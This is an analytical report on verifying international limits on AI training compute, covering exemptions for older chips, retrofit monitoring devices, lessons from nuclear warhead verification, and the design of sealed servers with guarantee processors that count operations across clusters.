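Inspectors would also have to watch the old chips being destroyed, or replacement would just move them from known data centres to unknown ones. Buyers would be easy to find. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

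### How much could an agreement leave unmonitored?

Exempting old chips costs nothing up front, but whether a gap of 1 per cent of world capacity is small depends on what the agreement forbids.

One possible rule would limit the total number of operations in a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision long used for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. About 2,900 H100s could reach that threshold in 100 days. In the same time, the 0.3 million H100-equivalents in the Ampere generation could in theory perform about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

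The same calculation can be reversed to find a safe exemption. If the limit is 10^26 operations and a violator is willing to train for a year, about 8,000 H100s or 25,000 A100s would be enough to reach it. To rule out a violation on capacity alone, the parties would have to keep the exempt stock in any one state below that number, which is about 0.02 per cent of the mid-2026 total. Exempting a whole generation of chips is far too generous for this kind of rule.

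The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that a cheat could gather the exempt chips and make them work together efficiently. Most A100s are scattered among many owners, but Scher and Thiergart caution against relying on this. Methods for spreading one training run over several sites are improving, and they expect a state that wanted to evade a ban to use them. Groups of around 5,000 chips could combine for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor relatively small data centres too. An agreement could exempt sites below some size, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites may miss small sites. A high size limit would therefore exempt the sites that are hardest to detect.

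An exemption would do less damage under a rule about running AI agents on a large scale. This work depends heavily on memory and fast links between chips, where newer designs have improved most. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell provides about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for it and Google's latest TPU about 14 per cent. All other chips, including every Hopper and Ampere, provide the other 13 per cent. These figures are calculated, and in a test with a real AI model Blackwell's top version reached only about half its calculated speed.

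Exempting Hopper chips would be risky under almost any rule. The Washington think tank IFP found that in December 2025 Hopper chips were the main type in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven. It also found that AI companies have kept using earlier chip generations to train frontier models for roughly four years.

Scher and Thiergart describe an intermediate option in which inspectors do not monitor old chips in detail but restrict how they connect. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text passes easily through a slow connection, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data that a shared training run requires. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

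### Counting the devices for a retrofit

Baker and colleagues think off-chip equipment may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. The number of devices depends on where the boundary goes. The estimates below assume eight chips per server and four servers per rack for Ampere and Hopper. For Blackwell, they assume Nvidia's most common layout, 72 chips per rack in 18 trays of four, and count each tray as a server.

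| One device for each | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 million | 5.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Server | 130,000 | 740,000 | 1.6 million |
| Rack | 32,000 | 185,000 | 90,000 |

There are more Blackwell chips than Hopper chips, but they fill half as many racks. Enclosing whole racks therefore suits Blackwell, and the dense wiring inside its racks also makes it awkward to separate one server from its neighbours. For older generations, it makes more sense to seal each server with its own monitoring processor.

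The real number of devices could be several times higher. A server with eight chips often has a separate network port for each chip, so a design that records traffic on every cable needs about one tap per chip. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest versions of network monitoring require redesigned hardware next to the AI chip, which makes the retrofit closer to a partial replacement.

The cost comparison favours retrofitting. If a device cost $10,000 to make and install, fitting one to each of the roughly 870,000 Ampere and Hopper servers would cost $8.7 billion. Replacement would become cheaper only if the price reached around $120,000 per server. The $10,000 figure is illustrative because nobody sells such a device. The comparison also makes retrofitting look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the electricity that new chips would save for the same work and the time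 servers would be out of service during installation.

Installers could reach a large part of the stock through a few companies and fewer than a hundred sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its *AI data centers* now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global capacity, up from 15 per cent in the earlier count that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Chips outside these companies and sites would take much longer, because they belong to many smaller owners whose equipment varies.

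### Waiting for old chips to matter less

The parties might do nothing about old chips and wait for new ones to outnumber them. Suppose that total capacity doubles every *D* months, that every added chip is verifiable and that no old chip retires. After *t* months, today's chips provide a fraction 2^(−*t*/*D*) of the total. With a doubling time of 10 months, this is 19 per cent after 24 months and 8 per cent after 36.

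The current rate is slightly faster. Li's estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a year corresponds to a doubling time of 8.7 months. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which agrees well with Li's estimate. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold growth a year covers the period from 2022, including the surge of 2023.

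| Growth in total capacity | Today's chips after 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 10 months | 19% | 8% |
| 2.6-fold a year (current estimate) | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold a year (older estimate) | 9% | 3% |
| Doubling every 18 months | 40% | 25% |
| No new chips | 100% | 100% |

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. If growth slowed so much that capacity took 18 months to double, today's chips would still provide a quarter of the total after three years.

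The last row, a halt in chip production, is the difficult case for ambitious agreements. If the parties halt production now, today's chips remain the entire stock. If they halt it a year after verifiable chips go on sale, older chips stay at about 38 per cent of the total. Permitting replacements for worn-out chips reduces the older share only slowly. With a typical life of five years, evenly spread ages and a fixed total, about a fifth of the original stock would retire each year, leaving 60 per cent after 24 months and 40 per cent after 36. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt in production as the fallback if the parties cannot track new chips reliably, so a strict agreement could easily lead to one. It would then depend almost completely on retrofitting the old chips or switching them off.

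The faster rows look better than they should partly because they assume that a falling share means a falling risk. The old chips, equivalent to 33 million H100s, can perform as many forbidden operations when they are 6 per cent of the total as when they were all of it. Ageing therefore helps with rules about the balance of power between states, where proportions matter, but helps little with a fixed limit on training.

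The other assumption is that verifiable chips go on sale today. Until verifiable chips are available, every new chip adds to the stock that needs replacing or retrofitting. If they arrive in 18 months and the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about four times as large as it is now.

### Why published timetables differ

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a much longer estimate, by Aarne and others, for verification functions built into chips. They estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take 4 more years before enough of the stock had these functions, which adds up to between five and a half and eight years.

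The two estimates differ mostly because they cover different stages. Scher and Thiergart's two years cover the work up to a tested design, but not manufacturing or installation. The longer estimate continues until the chips are widespread, so it includes the time for new chips to replace old ones, which a retrofit avoids. Its four years for deployment also seem cautious given recent growth. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and every manufacturer took part from the first day, chips from before the changeover would fall below 10 per cent of capacity in about two and a half years.

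Researchers also disagree about how ready the technology is. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and placed on-chip metering, which in the review includes the guarantee processor, among those that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more conservative rating. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a separate processor, and this loss could be the hardest part of a retrofit. Baker and colleagues (2025) give no date, but they expect both on-chip and off-chip methods to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced substantially.

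Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sound more optimistic because they ask whether there is any way to keep known facilities from violating an agreement. If monitoring leaves doubt about a group of chips, inspectors can cut the power and check that it stays off. This requires no new technology, but it loses the computing capacity that a retrofit would preserve. They do not address whether governments or companies would accept that loss.

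Some of the remaining disagreement is about how much security is needed. Ansari argues that equipment for a treaty should reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, and need not resist every attack. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. Such an enclosure is harder to build, test and install in a working data centre than equipment that only reveals tampering, and a false alarm could destroy a server worth several hundred thousand dollars.

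## Simple monitoring hardware that both sides can check: a precedent from nuclear inspection

A retrofit could put hundreds of thousands of monitoring devices into the Prover's buildings, and both sides would have to trust them. Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem for decades, with far fewer devices. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* notes that past treaties had no reliable way to verify that a state had dismantled a warhead, so they dealt with missiles and bombers instead. A treaty on the warheads themselves would require inspectors to establish that the object in a closed container is a real warhead and not a dummy.

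### The warhead problem

Every nuclear weapon emits gamma rays that depend on its isotopes, their mass and their arrangement, so a detector outside the container could recognise a warhead. But the same readings would help a foreign expert work out the design, so the state that owns the warhead (the host) can't let inspectors see them. The inspectors can't simply rely on the host's equipment either. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection site can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

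The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that analyses the sensitive measurement internally and shows only whether the object passed, which takes no more than a green or red lamp. The host must be confident that the device leaks nothing else, even when it malfunctions, and the inspectors must be confident that the real measurement controls the lamp, not a hidden switch. These demands conflict because the inspectors may want to take the device apart after the measurement, when it could still hold secret data.

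Some information barriers test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspectors have good reason to consider genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Template devices can use simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template safely, because even a crude one is sensitive. Glaser and colleagues reduced a 2017 measurement of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball to 12 numbers, and they note that 12 such numbers from a real warhead would typically count as highly sensitive.

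In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that after about thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a device that both sides would accept. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. One American system used five computers, its successor ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's own 2015 prototype had an 866-megahertz processor running Linux. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) concludes from this history that attempts at mutually trusted electronics have failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips.

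### A detector built around a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser built their next detector around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, using an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with tens of billions in an AI chip, and runs at about 1 megahertz, which leaves little room for hidden software. Its designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for use against an inspection device that nobody had yet conceived. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so both sides have a public reference to check it against.

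A measurement takes five steps:

1. A gamma ray hits a crystal of sodium iodide and produces a flash of light. A sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height shows the ray's energy.
2. An expansion card holds the peak of the pulse and converts it into a number from 0 to 255. This takes about 50 microseconds, during which the device misses any other ray.
3. The 6502 adds one to the count for that energy. It stops at 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection.
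4. Thorium welding rods around the crystal emit gamma rays of a known energy. The processor finds their peak and rescales the data to put it in the right place.
5. The processor merges the 256 counts into 12 broad bins and compares them with the template.

The comparison is a chi-squared test, χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ, where *M*ᵢ is the measured count in a bin and *T*ᵢ is the template's count. If the template's count is 10,000 and the measured count is 10,100, the bin adds 1 to the total. A difference of that size is ordinary random scatter. If the measured count is 10,500, the bin adds 25. The object passes if the total stays below an agreed threshold. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, small enough for both sides to read every instruction.

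Kütt and Glaser tested the device on laboratory sources. A cobalt-60 source represented the genuine warhead, and the same source with a weak caesium-137 source behind it represented the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. They chose a threshold of 100 arbitrarily, since real parties would have to negotiate how often the device may reject a genuine warhead or accept a fake. The test shows that a very weak computer can tell these sources apart, but it did not include normal differences between warheads of one type or a host trying to fool the detector. The expansion cards also contain a commercial power module and a converter chip, which both sides would have to check or replace.

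Kütt and Glaser left examining the 6502 itself for later. They suggested using a high-resolution X-ray microscope to compare it with the known circuit, or confirming its age and origin. Checking a 6502 should be far easier than checking an AI chip, because it measures only 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres and has features of about 8 micrometres. At half a micrometre per pixel, an image of the whole chip would need only about 67 million pixels, roughly what a good camera records in one photograph.

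### From the warhead to the AI chip

An enclosure can use the same approach. Inspectors can check a complex warhead with a simple detector, and an AI chip can likewise be as complex as its maker wants if the guarantee depends on a simpler device at the enclosure's boundary. Here that device is a tap on the cable. The tap sends out commitments, and the yes-or-no answer comes later, after a secured facility has checked the declared work.

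AI traffic is easier to check than a warhead in one respect, because two taps on the same cable receive the same bits. They must therefore produce identical commitments, and any mismatch points to a fault or to tampering. Detectors placed beside the same warhead catch different gamma rays, so their counts never match exactly.

The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. But inspections under the US–Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurements. Nuclear states have not yet solved the problem of confirming something about a secret object without revealing the secret, which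 a tap on an AI server has to do.

### Gaining trust in a monitor

A monitor is easier to examine if it is made with an older manufacturing process, though the process need not be as old as the 6502's. In the blind test by Puschner and colleagues, the searchers found every planted change on chips down to the 40-nanometre generation, whose features are about 200 times smaller than the 6502's, although they examined only the lowest layer. A small chip can still be insecure. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of. Such modules guard secret keys, however, and a tap may not need a key if a guarded cable carries its output to the Verifier.

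Joint development guards against a backdoor in the design itself. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet teams created and tested nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War. They also suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a serious flaw. Open designs seem to attract scrutiny. The expert who told Baker and colleagues about the broken security modules also described a laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, which is much easier to study.

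The parties would then have to supervise the factory as well. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several safeguards and concentrating on the chips where an attack would do the most harm. Chips used for monitoring would be obvious candidates, and their makers have fewer trade secrets to lose if the manufacturing process is old.

Random teardown requires less cooperation, and it suits monitors better than AI chips because monitors should be much cheaper. The parties could make twice as many monitors as they need and destroy a random half. If someone had altered ten of them, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that the destroyed half included at least one of the ten. A single altered monitor would still have an even chance of being in the half that is kept, and the inspectors would have to recognise the change in any altered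 monitor they examined.

Under New START, a treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, Russian inspectors spent 30 days examining new American radiation detection equipment before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News. But the American team built fewer than 24 sets, and a large retrofit would have too many taps to examine each one that closely.

The parties could also avoid needing to agree on one trustworthy device. Harack and colleagues suggest installing two independently designed systems that compute the same commitments, with only the Prover's system keeping a copy of the data. If the commitments don't match, a third system from a neutral supplier could help determine which system was wrong.

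Cankaya and colleagues have worked out a detailed version of this. The Verifier's device computes commitments from the traffic and sends them out through an optical fibre. A glass splitter with no electronics gives the Prover a copy of everything on that fibre. The Prover recomputes the commitments from its own data to check whether the device is sending anything else. The Prover's equipment also re-times the signal, because the device could otherwise hide a message in the gaps between pulses. Another splitter lets the Verifier's device check that the re-timing has not changed the commitments.

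Recomputing works only when there is one right answer. Network traffic also contains numbers that must be unpredictable for security, and whoever chose them could use them to carry a message. For these numbers, each side commits to a random number before either side reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

Mutual checking probably requires the least from chip manufacturers, because each side needs to trust only the device it supplied. It requires more from the building, because the Verifier's device may have access to the Prover's unencrypted data, so the Prover has to make sure the device cannot transmit by radio or any other route. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their design in software but had not built the hardware when they published it in April 2026.

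### When a checkable chip is too slow

The 6502 is fast enough for a warhead measurement because the measurement produces only 262,144 one-byte readings over two minutes or more. A network link of 100 gigabits per second, which Cankaya and colleagues call typical at the edge of a data centre, carries that much data in 21 microseconds, and links inside a pod can be faster. At 100 gigabits per second, 12,500 bytes would arrive during each clock cycle of a 1-megahertz processor.

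Harack and colleagues warn that chips simple enough to inspect will probably be slower, and that the penalty will be worst in AI chips and the network hardware that connects them. But a monitor performs several tasks, and not all of them need speed:

| Task | Data to handle | Could a slow, checkable chip do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning light in the fibre into bits | All traffic | No, fast links need a complex signal processor |
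| Computing commitments | All traffic | Probably, with many simple circuits side by side |
| Re-timing traffic and overwriting its unpredictable numbers | All traffic | Doubtful, because the device must keep track of every open connection |
| Comparing commitments and releasing a result | Short strings | Yes |
| Re-executing declared work | A sample | No, this takes AI chips |

Computing commitments is repetitive enough to divide among many slow circuits. SHA-256, a hash function commonly used for this, processes 64 bytes in 64 steps. A circuit that performs one step per tick at 100 megahertz handles 0.8 gigabits per second, so 125 of them could keep up with a 100-gigabit link, each working on a different group of packets. With one 32-byte commitment per megabyte of traffic, the link would produce only about 3 megabits of commitments per second, which a cheap microcontroller could compare.

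Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at only about 39 megabits per second, but specialised hardware is much faster. They cite a device built from network switching hardware that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. But using a fast commercial switch brings back the problem of inspecting a complex chip.

The signal processor that reads the light is also hard to avoid. If it alters the bits, the commitments will be wrong even if the next chip is simple. Cankaya notes that national security agencies need years and expensive infrastructure to secure such processors even for their own use. Two taps with processors from different suppliers would help, since an attacker would have to compromise both in the same way. A complete system can use fast, untrusted hardware for the demanding computation and a small trusted device to check the result.

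A slower monitor could record only a random sample of the traffic, an option Baker and colleagues include in their description of network taps. It would still have a good chance of detecting a large hidden transfer, but it would probably miss a result only a few bytes long.

### Altered and substituted chips

A chip's age offers protection only if the chip is actually old. The 6502 is still in production, and a state with its own chip industry could make a convincing imitation. At a modern density of 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a circuit with as many transistors as the entire 6502 would cover about 42 square micrometres, less than an 8-micrometre square, the size of one feature on the original chip. It would take up only about 170 pixels in the half-micrometre image, so inspectors would have to look much more closely than the original design requires.

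Even a very sharp image might miss some tampering. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an attacker can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor, for instance by changing the dopants. The 6502's small size also helps here, because testers could run the chip alongside a simulation of its published circuit and compare the two at every clock tick. They could still miss a change that takes effect only after a rare trigger.

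Someone could also swap a clean chip for an altered one after the inspection, which a better microscope would not prevent. The inspectors would have to select the chips at random and guard them until installation. Baker and colleagues propose then keeping the monitors in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspecting a random sample.

Some nuclear researchers try to avoid these problems by relying less on digital electronics. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an analogue information barrier. The neutron method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* places a filter containing a kilogram or two of plutonium in the beam, so that the inspectors' detector measures only the warhead and the filter combined. The optical splitter is the closest equivalent on a network, because it is a piece of glass with no transistors to alter. But it can only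 copy light, so a chip still has to compute the commitments.

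## The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee: a sealed server with its own monitoring processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, seals one or more AI chips in a case with a small, auditable guarantee processor, which monitors the chips and signs statements about their work. Unlike a network tap, which can only record traffic, the guarantee processor can also stop the chips if configured to do so.

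### From automatic rules to signed evidence

David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, developed the original idea. His chips would have enforced an agreed set of rules on their own, anywhere, so no authority would have needed to know who owned them. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* requires that nobody, however well equipped, be able to bypass the check without ruining the chip, and that governments be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Chip registers and human inspections would then be unnecessary. The target for convincing prototypes was the end of 2025.

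In the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues turned the idea into a more concrete design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), with one AI chip per case and a mechanism that would destroy the chip if anyone broke in. They also described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI chip. They did not expect this prototype to meet their security requirements.

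By April 2025 the same group had given up part of its original plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that a chip cannot observe whether its user has malicious intent, and that researchers cannot yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. Nobody could justify trusting a new enclosure and update system to be flawless, so early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the devices and where they are. The group kept automatic enforcement as an option but gave equal weight to devices that only produce evidence. The design also became easier to install. Several chips could share a case, and Petrie and Aarne suggested adding the guarantee processor to existing servers through the network card.

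The 2025 ARIA-commissioned reports mention a prototype that monitors a chip by precisely measuring its power draw. That is much less than the full design, and Ansari's April 2026 review still listed the guarantee processor among the mechanisms without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a serious development effort would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their figures for the separate projects total about 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results into one system. IFP has since published a call for a three-year programme of about $30 million to produce a mature prototype that industry could develop further.

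### One training run, from input to signature

Suppose two states have agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a company is training a model on sealed servers. The training data, the program and the results from other servers all enter each server through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The program reaches the AI chip as a series of kernels, short pieces of code that each perform one kind of calculation on large blocks of numbers.

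The company's software declares each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks and storing the result in a third. The guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the result and compares it with what the chip has stored. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as fast as one of the 192 arithmetic units on a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat roughly half a per cent of the chip's work. That is ample, because a few thousand random checks are enough to expose even rare false results.

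The processor links the checked operations into a compute graph, a record of which inputs and operations produced each block of data. A full record would soon become unmanageable. If each chip ran 10 kernels per second and each kernel added a kilobyte, a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second. The guarantee processors therefore have to summarise the record as they go, keeping only what the rule requires, which here is the number of operations.

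Recalculation confirms that the chip did the declared work, but it doesn't show that the chip did nothing else. To rule out undeclared work, a verifier has to check that the declared work and idle time account for everything the chip could have done. If the chip can run faster than its specification, this check wouldn't account for the extra capacity.

When training ends, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing a hash of the finished model (a short string that identifies it) and a statement that the training took fewer than 10^26 operations. The company can give the certificate to the Verifier without revealing the exact count, the data or the code. As with confidential computing, the Verifier relies on a signed report, but here the signature comes from a simple processor that the Verifier has been able to examine.

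If someone tries to open the case, battery-powered sensors should detect the attempt and erase the signing key. The Verifier also needs to learn of the tampering, so each device could regularly send a signal that it is intact, and inspectors would investigate any device that stopped sending it. To prevent future violations as well, the device has to disable the AI chip before the intruder can disconnect the guarantee processor. Charged capacitors could do this by applying a destructive voltage to the chip, and engineers could add them to existing hardware. Microscopic one-time switches scattered through the chip's circuits could also disable it, but the chip's designer would have to include them from the start. All of these measures depend on sensors that work reliably around hot, vibrating servers.

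Repairs are a more ordinary problem for a sealed server. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unplanned stops. If every stop had required a technician to open an eight-chip server, each server would have been opened about one and a half times a year on average. Many faults can be fixed without opening the server, but a server that nobody may open still has to contain spare chips or keep working after some chips fail.

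### The interlock

If the guarantee processor relied on readings from the AI chip, a compromised chip could supply false ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. It can record everything that passes and block anything that breaks a rule. Engineers can treat the chip as a black box, so its designer has fewer secrets to disclose and the interlock can be adapted to a new chip more quickly.

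The disadvantage of an interlock is that it has to keep up with the traffic or it will delay the chip, whereas a device that reads a meter can be slow. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor access to a simple buffer on the data path and leave the rest of the networking to ordinary fast hardware. Both sides would then have less circuitry to examine, but they would still have to confirm that the fast hardware cannot send data around the buffer.

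Engineers could build the interlock into the AI chip or add it to a finished server:

| | Built into the chip or its circuit board | Added to a finished server |
|---|---|---|
| Works with existing chips | No | Yes |
| Whose help it needs | The chip's designer | The data-centre operator and some component makers |
| What it can observe | Potentially, signals inside the chip | Traffic through the replaced parts, and perhaps copies of memory |
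| Main weakness | Outsiders struggle to audit part of a proprietary chip | An attacker can more easily separate it from the chip |
| Estimated time | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier work | 2 to 4 years, if it fits easily into current servers |

The built-in version also makes diversion harder. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, someone could steal AI chips on their way to the factory that adds it. Putting both on the same piece of silicon removes this opportunity because every AI chip is made with its guarantee processor.

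Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre operators would normally accept a cost increase of only 1 or 2 per cent. They put the limit at 5 per cent if regulations required the equipment and at 20 per cent with strong support from senior leaders. An illustrative $10,000 device in a $300,000 server would add about 3 per cent, so a retrofit would probably need at least a legal requirement.

### What a replaced network card can and cannot observe

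Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It connects a server to the others in its cluster, and operators can already buy it as a separate component from another supplier. Amazon puts its own cards in its servers and uses them as a security barrier between customers. The newest cards in 2025 could handle 100 gigabytes per second and had programmable processors and encryption circuits.

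A server has several other connections, however:

| Connection | Approximate speed | Can the retrofit intercept it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip to its own memory | 3,000 GB/s (H100) | No, though a card may be able to request copies |
| AI chip to nearby AI chips, through Nvidia's NVLink | 900 GB/s (H100) | Not with a network card |
| Server to the rest of the cluster | Up to 100 GB/s per card | Yes, with a replacement card |
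| Server to storage and the internet | Varies | Yes, but it uses a separate network that needs its own monitor |
| Server to the maintenance network | Low | Yes, with a replacement management module |

NVLink is the most awkward connection. In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, each tray has four AI chips and four cards for the cluster network, but its NVLink cables run to switches elsewhere in the rack. If engineers sealed each tray and replaced only its network cards, the four chips could still exchange data with the other 68 over NVLink, bypassing the monitored cards. The enclosure would have to surround the whole rack, or every NVLink connection would need its own interlock. Even with the whole rack enclosed, the retrofit needs about one new card per AI chip.

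The card might get more information by reading the AI chip's memory directly, which Nvidia already allows other companies' devices to do. But the data passes through several components before it reaches the card, and a sophisticated owner might alter it on the way. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked such reads, so an operator could not use both until Nvidia changed one of them. Reading memory would also not reveal calculations that stayed inside the chip's arithmetic circuits, or a hidden store of data that the card had no address for.

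Replacing the management module instead would disrupt the server less. The module already measures power and can plug into a standard slot, but it sits away from the main flow of data, so its readings are easier to fake. Updating the existing firmware would be quicker still, but the component's manufacturer would have to sign the new version, and the Verifier would have to trust a chip it cannot fully inspect.

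### Admitting a server to a cluster

A large training run uses thousands of servers, and each guarantee processor can observe only its own. To follow the whole job, the processors need to know which devices are exchanging data and that nobody has altered the data on the way. Petrie and Aarne call their procedure encrypted cluster formation. It relies on public keys, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only one device can read:

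1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its recipients. It can look them up in a stored table, or it can ask an outside authority, which may refuse.
3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing traffic, encrypts this key separately for each recipient and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read and authenticate the data that follows.

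A device that isn't on the list receives only unreadable data. An agreement could therefore limit how many chips work together. If the processors have to request keys from an authority, the authority learns the shape of every cluster before work starts. Network switches that do calculations on passing data would also need guarantee processors, because they would have to decrypt the data first.

Encryption takes a noticeable but manageable amount of computing. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte, including checking that the data are authentic. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so encrypting *B* bytes per second takes the equivalent of 75*B* / (1.98 × 10^15) of its capacity. This is about 0.5 per cent for a 128-gigabyte-per-second link out of the server and 3 per cent for all NVLink traffic. Encrypting everything that moves between the chip and its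 memory would take 11 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. An attacker who breaks into one device can therefore read all the traffic of every sender that device receives from, and forge messages from those senders. Senders could limit forgery by occasionally using a private key, which no recipient holds, to sign a summary of what they have sent, but this would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

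### Counting operations across many chips

A developer could claim that a data centre spends 20 per cent of its time on training and 80 per cent on answering users when the whole data centre is working on one training run. It could also present one long run as several unrelated ones. Multiplying the number of chips by their working hours would not expose either lie. Petrie and Aarne instead attach a history to the data, so that each result carries a count of all the operations that could have contributed to it.

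A single running total would not work. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 and has counted its own work twice. Each interlock therefore keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip. Write *L*ᵢ[*s*] for the entry that interlock *i* holds for chip *s*:

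1. At the start, the operator cuts the power to every AI chip for long enough to clear its memory. Each interlock chooses a new identity for the session and sets its own entry, *L*ᵢ[*i*], to zero.
2. When the local chip performs *f* operations, the interlock adds *f* to *L*ᵢ[*i*].
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches a copy of its whole log.
4. When data arrive from interlock *j*, interlock *i* compares the two logs and keeps the larger number for every chip: *L*ᵢ[*s*] becomes max(*L*ᵢ[*s*], *L*ⱼ[*s*]).

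The count for any result is the sum of the entries, Σₛ *L*ᵢ[*s*]. In the example, A receives a log with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A already has the 2,000 for itself and doesn't count that amount twice, so the sum is 3,000, which is correct. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes. That would add 3 per cent to a one-gigabyte transfer, but it would make short messages much larger unless some devices summarised the log for groups of chips.

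Step 2 is the weak point because the interlock needs a source for *f*. If it reads the AI chip's own performance counter and an altered chip reports half its work, the entry will be half what it should be, and the rest of the procedure will not correct the error. If every chip does this, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations will appear to meet a limit of 10^26.

The interlock can set an upper bound on the number of operations without relying on the chip's own reports, by using its own clock to measure how long the chip has been switched on and multiplying that time by the chip's top speed. If the top speed is right, the true count cannot exceed this bound, but it can be far lower. An H100 doing 16-bit training at 40 per cent efficiency performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, while its top speed with 8-bit numbers is almost 2 × 10^15. The bound would be about five times the true count, so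 an honest company would reach the 10^26 limit after only 2 × 10^25 operations. Power measurements and recalculated samples could narrow the gap, since a chip reported as mostly idle should not draw full power. How much they would narrow it is an open question, and it matters more to the accuracy of the count than anything in the other three steps.

Some other errors are easier to contain. For example, a chip may keep working while it sends a long result, after the interlock has attached the log. The interlock can add an allowance to its own entry in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds the allowance. Because recipients keep the largest number instead of adding the numbers together, the allowance inflates each entry only once. With 10,000 chips and an allowance of 10^15 operations each, the total error is at most 10^19 operations, or one ten-millionth of the limit.

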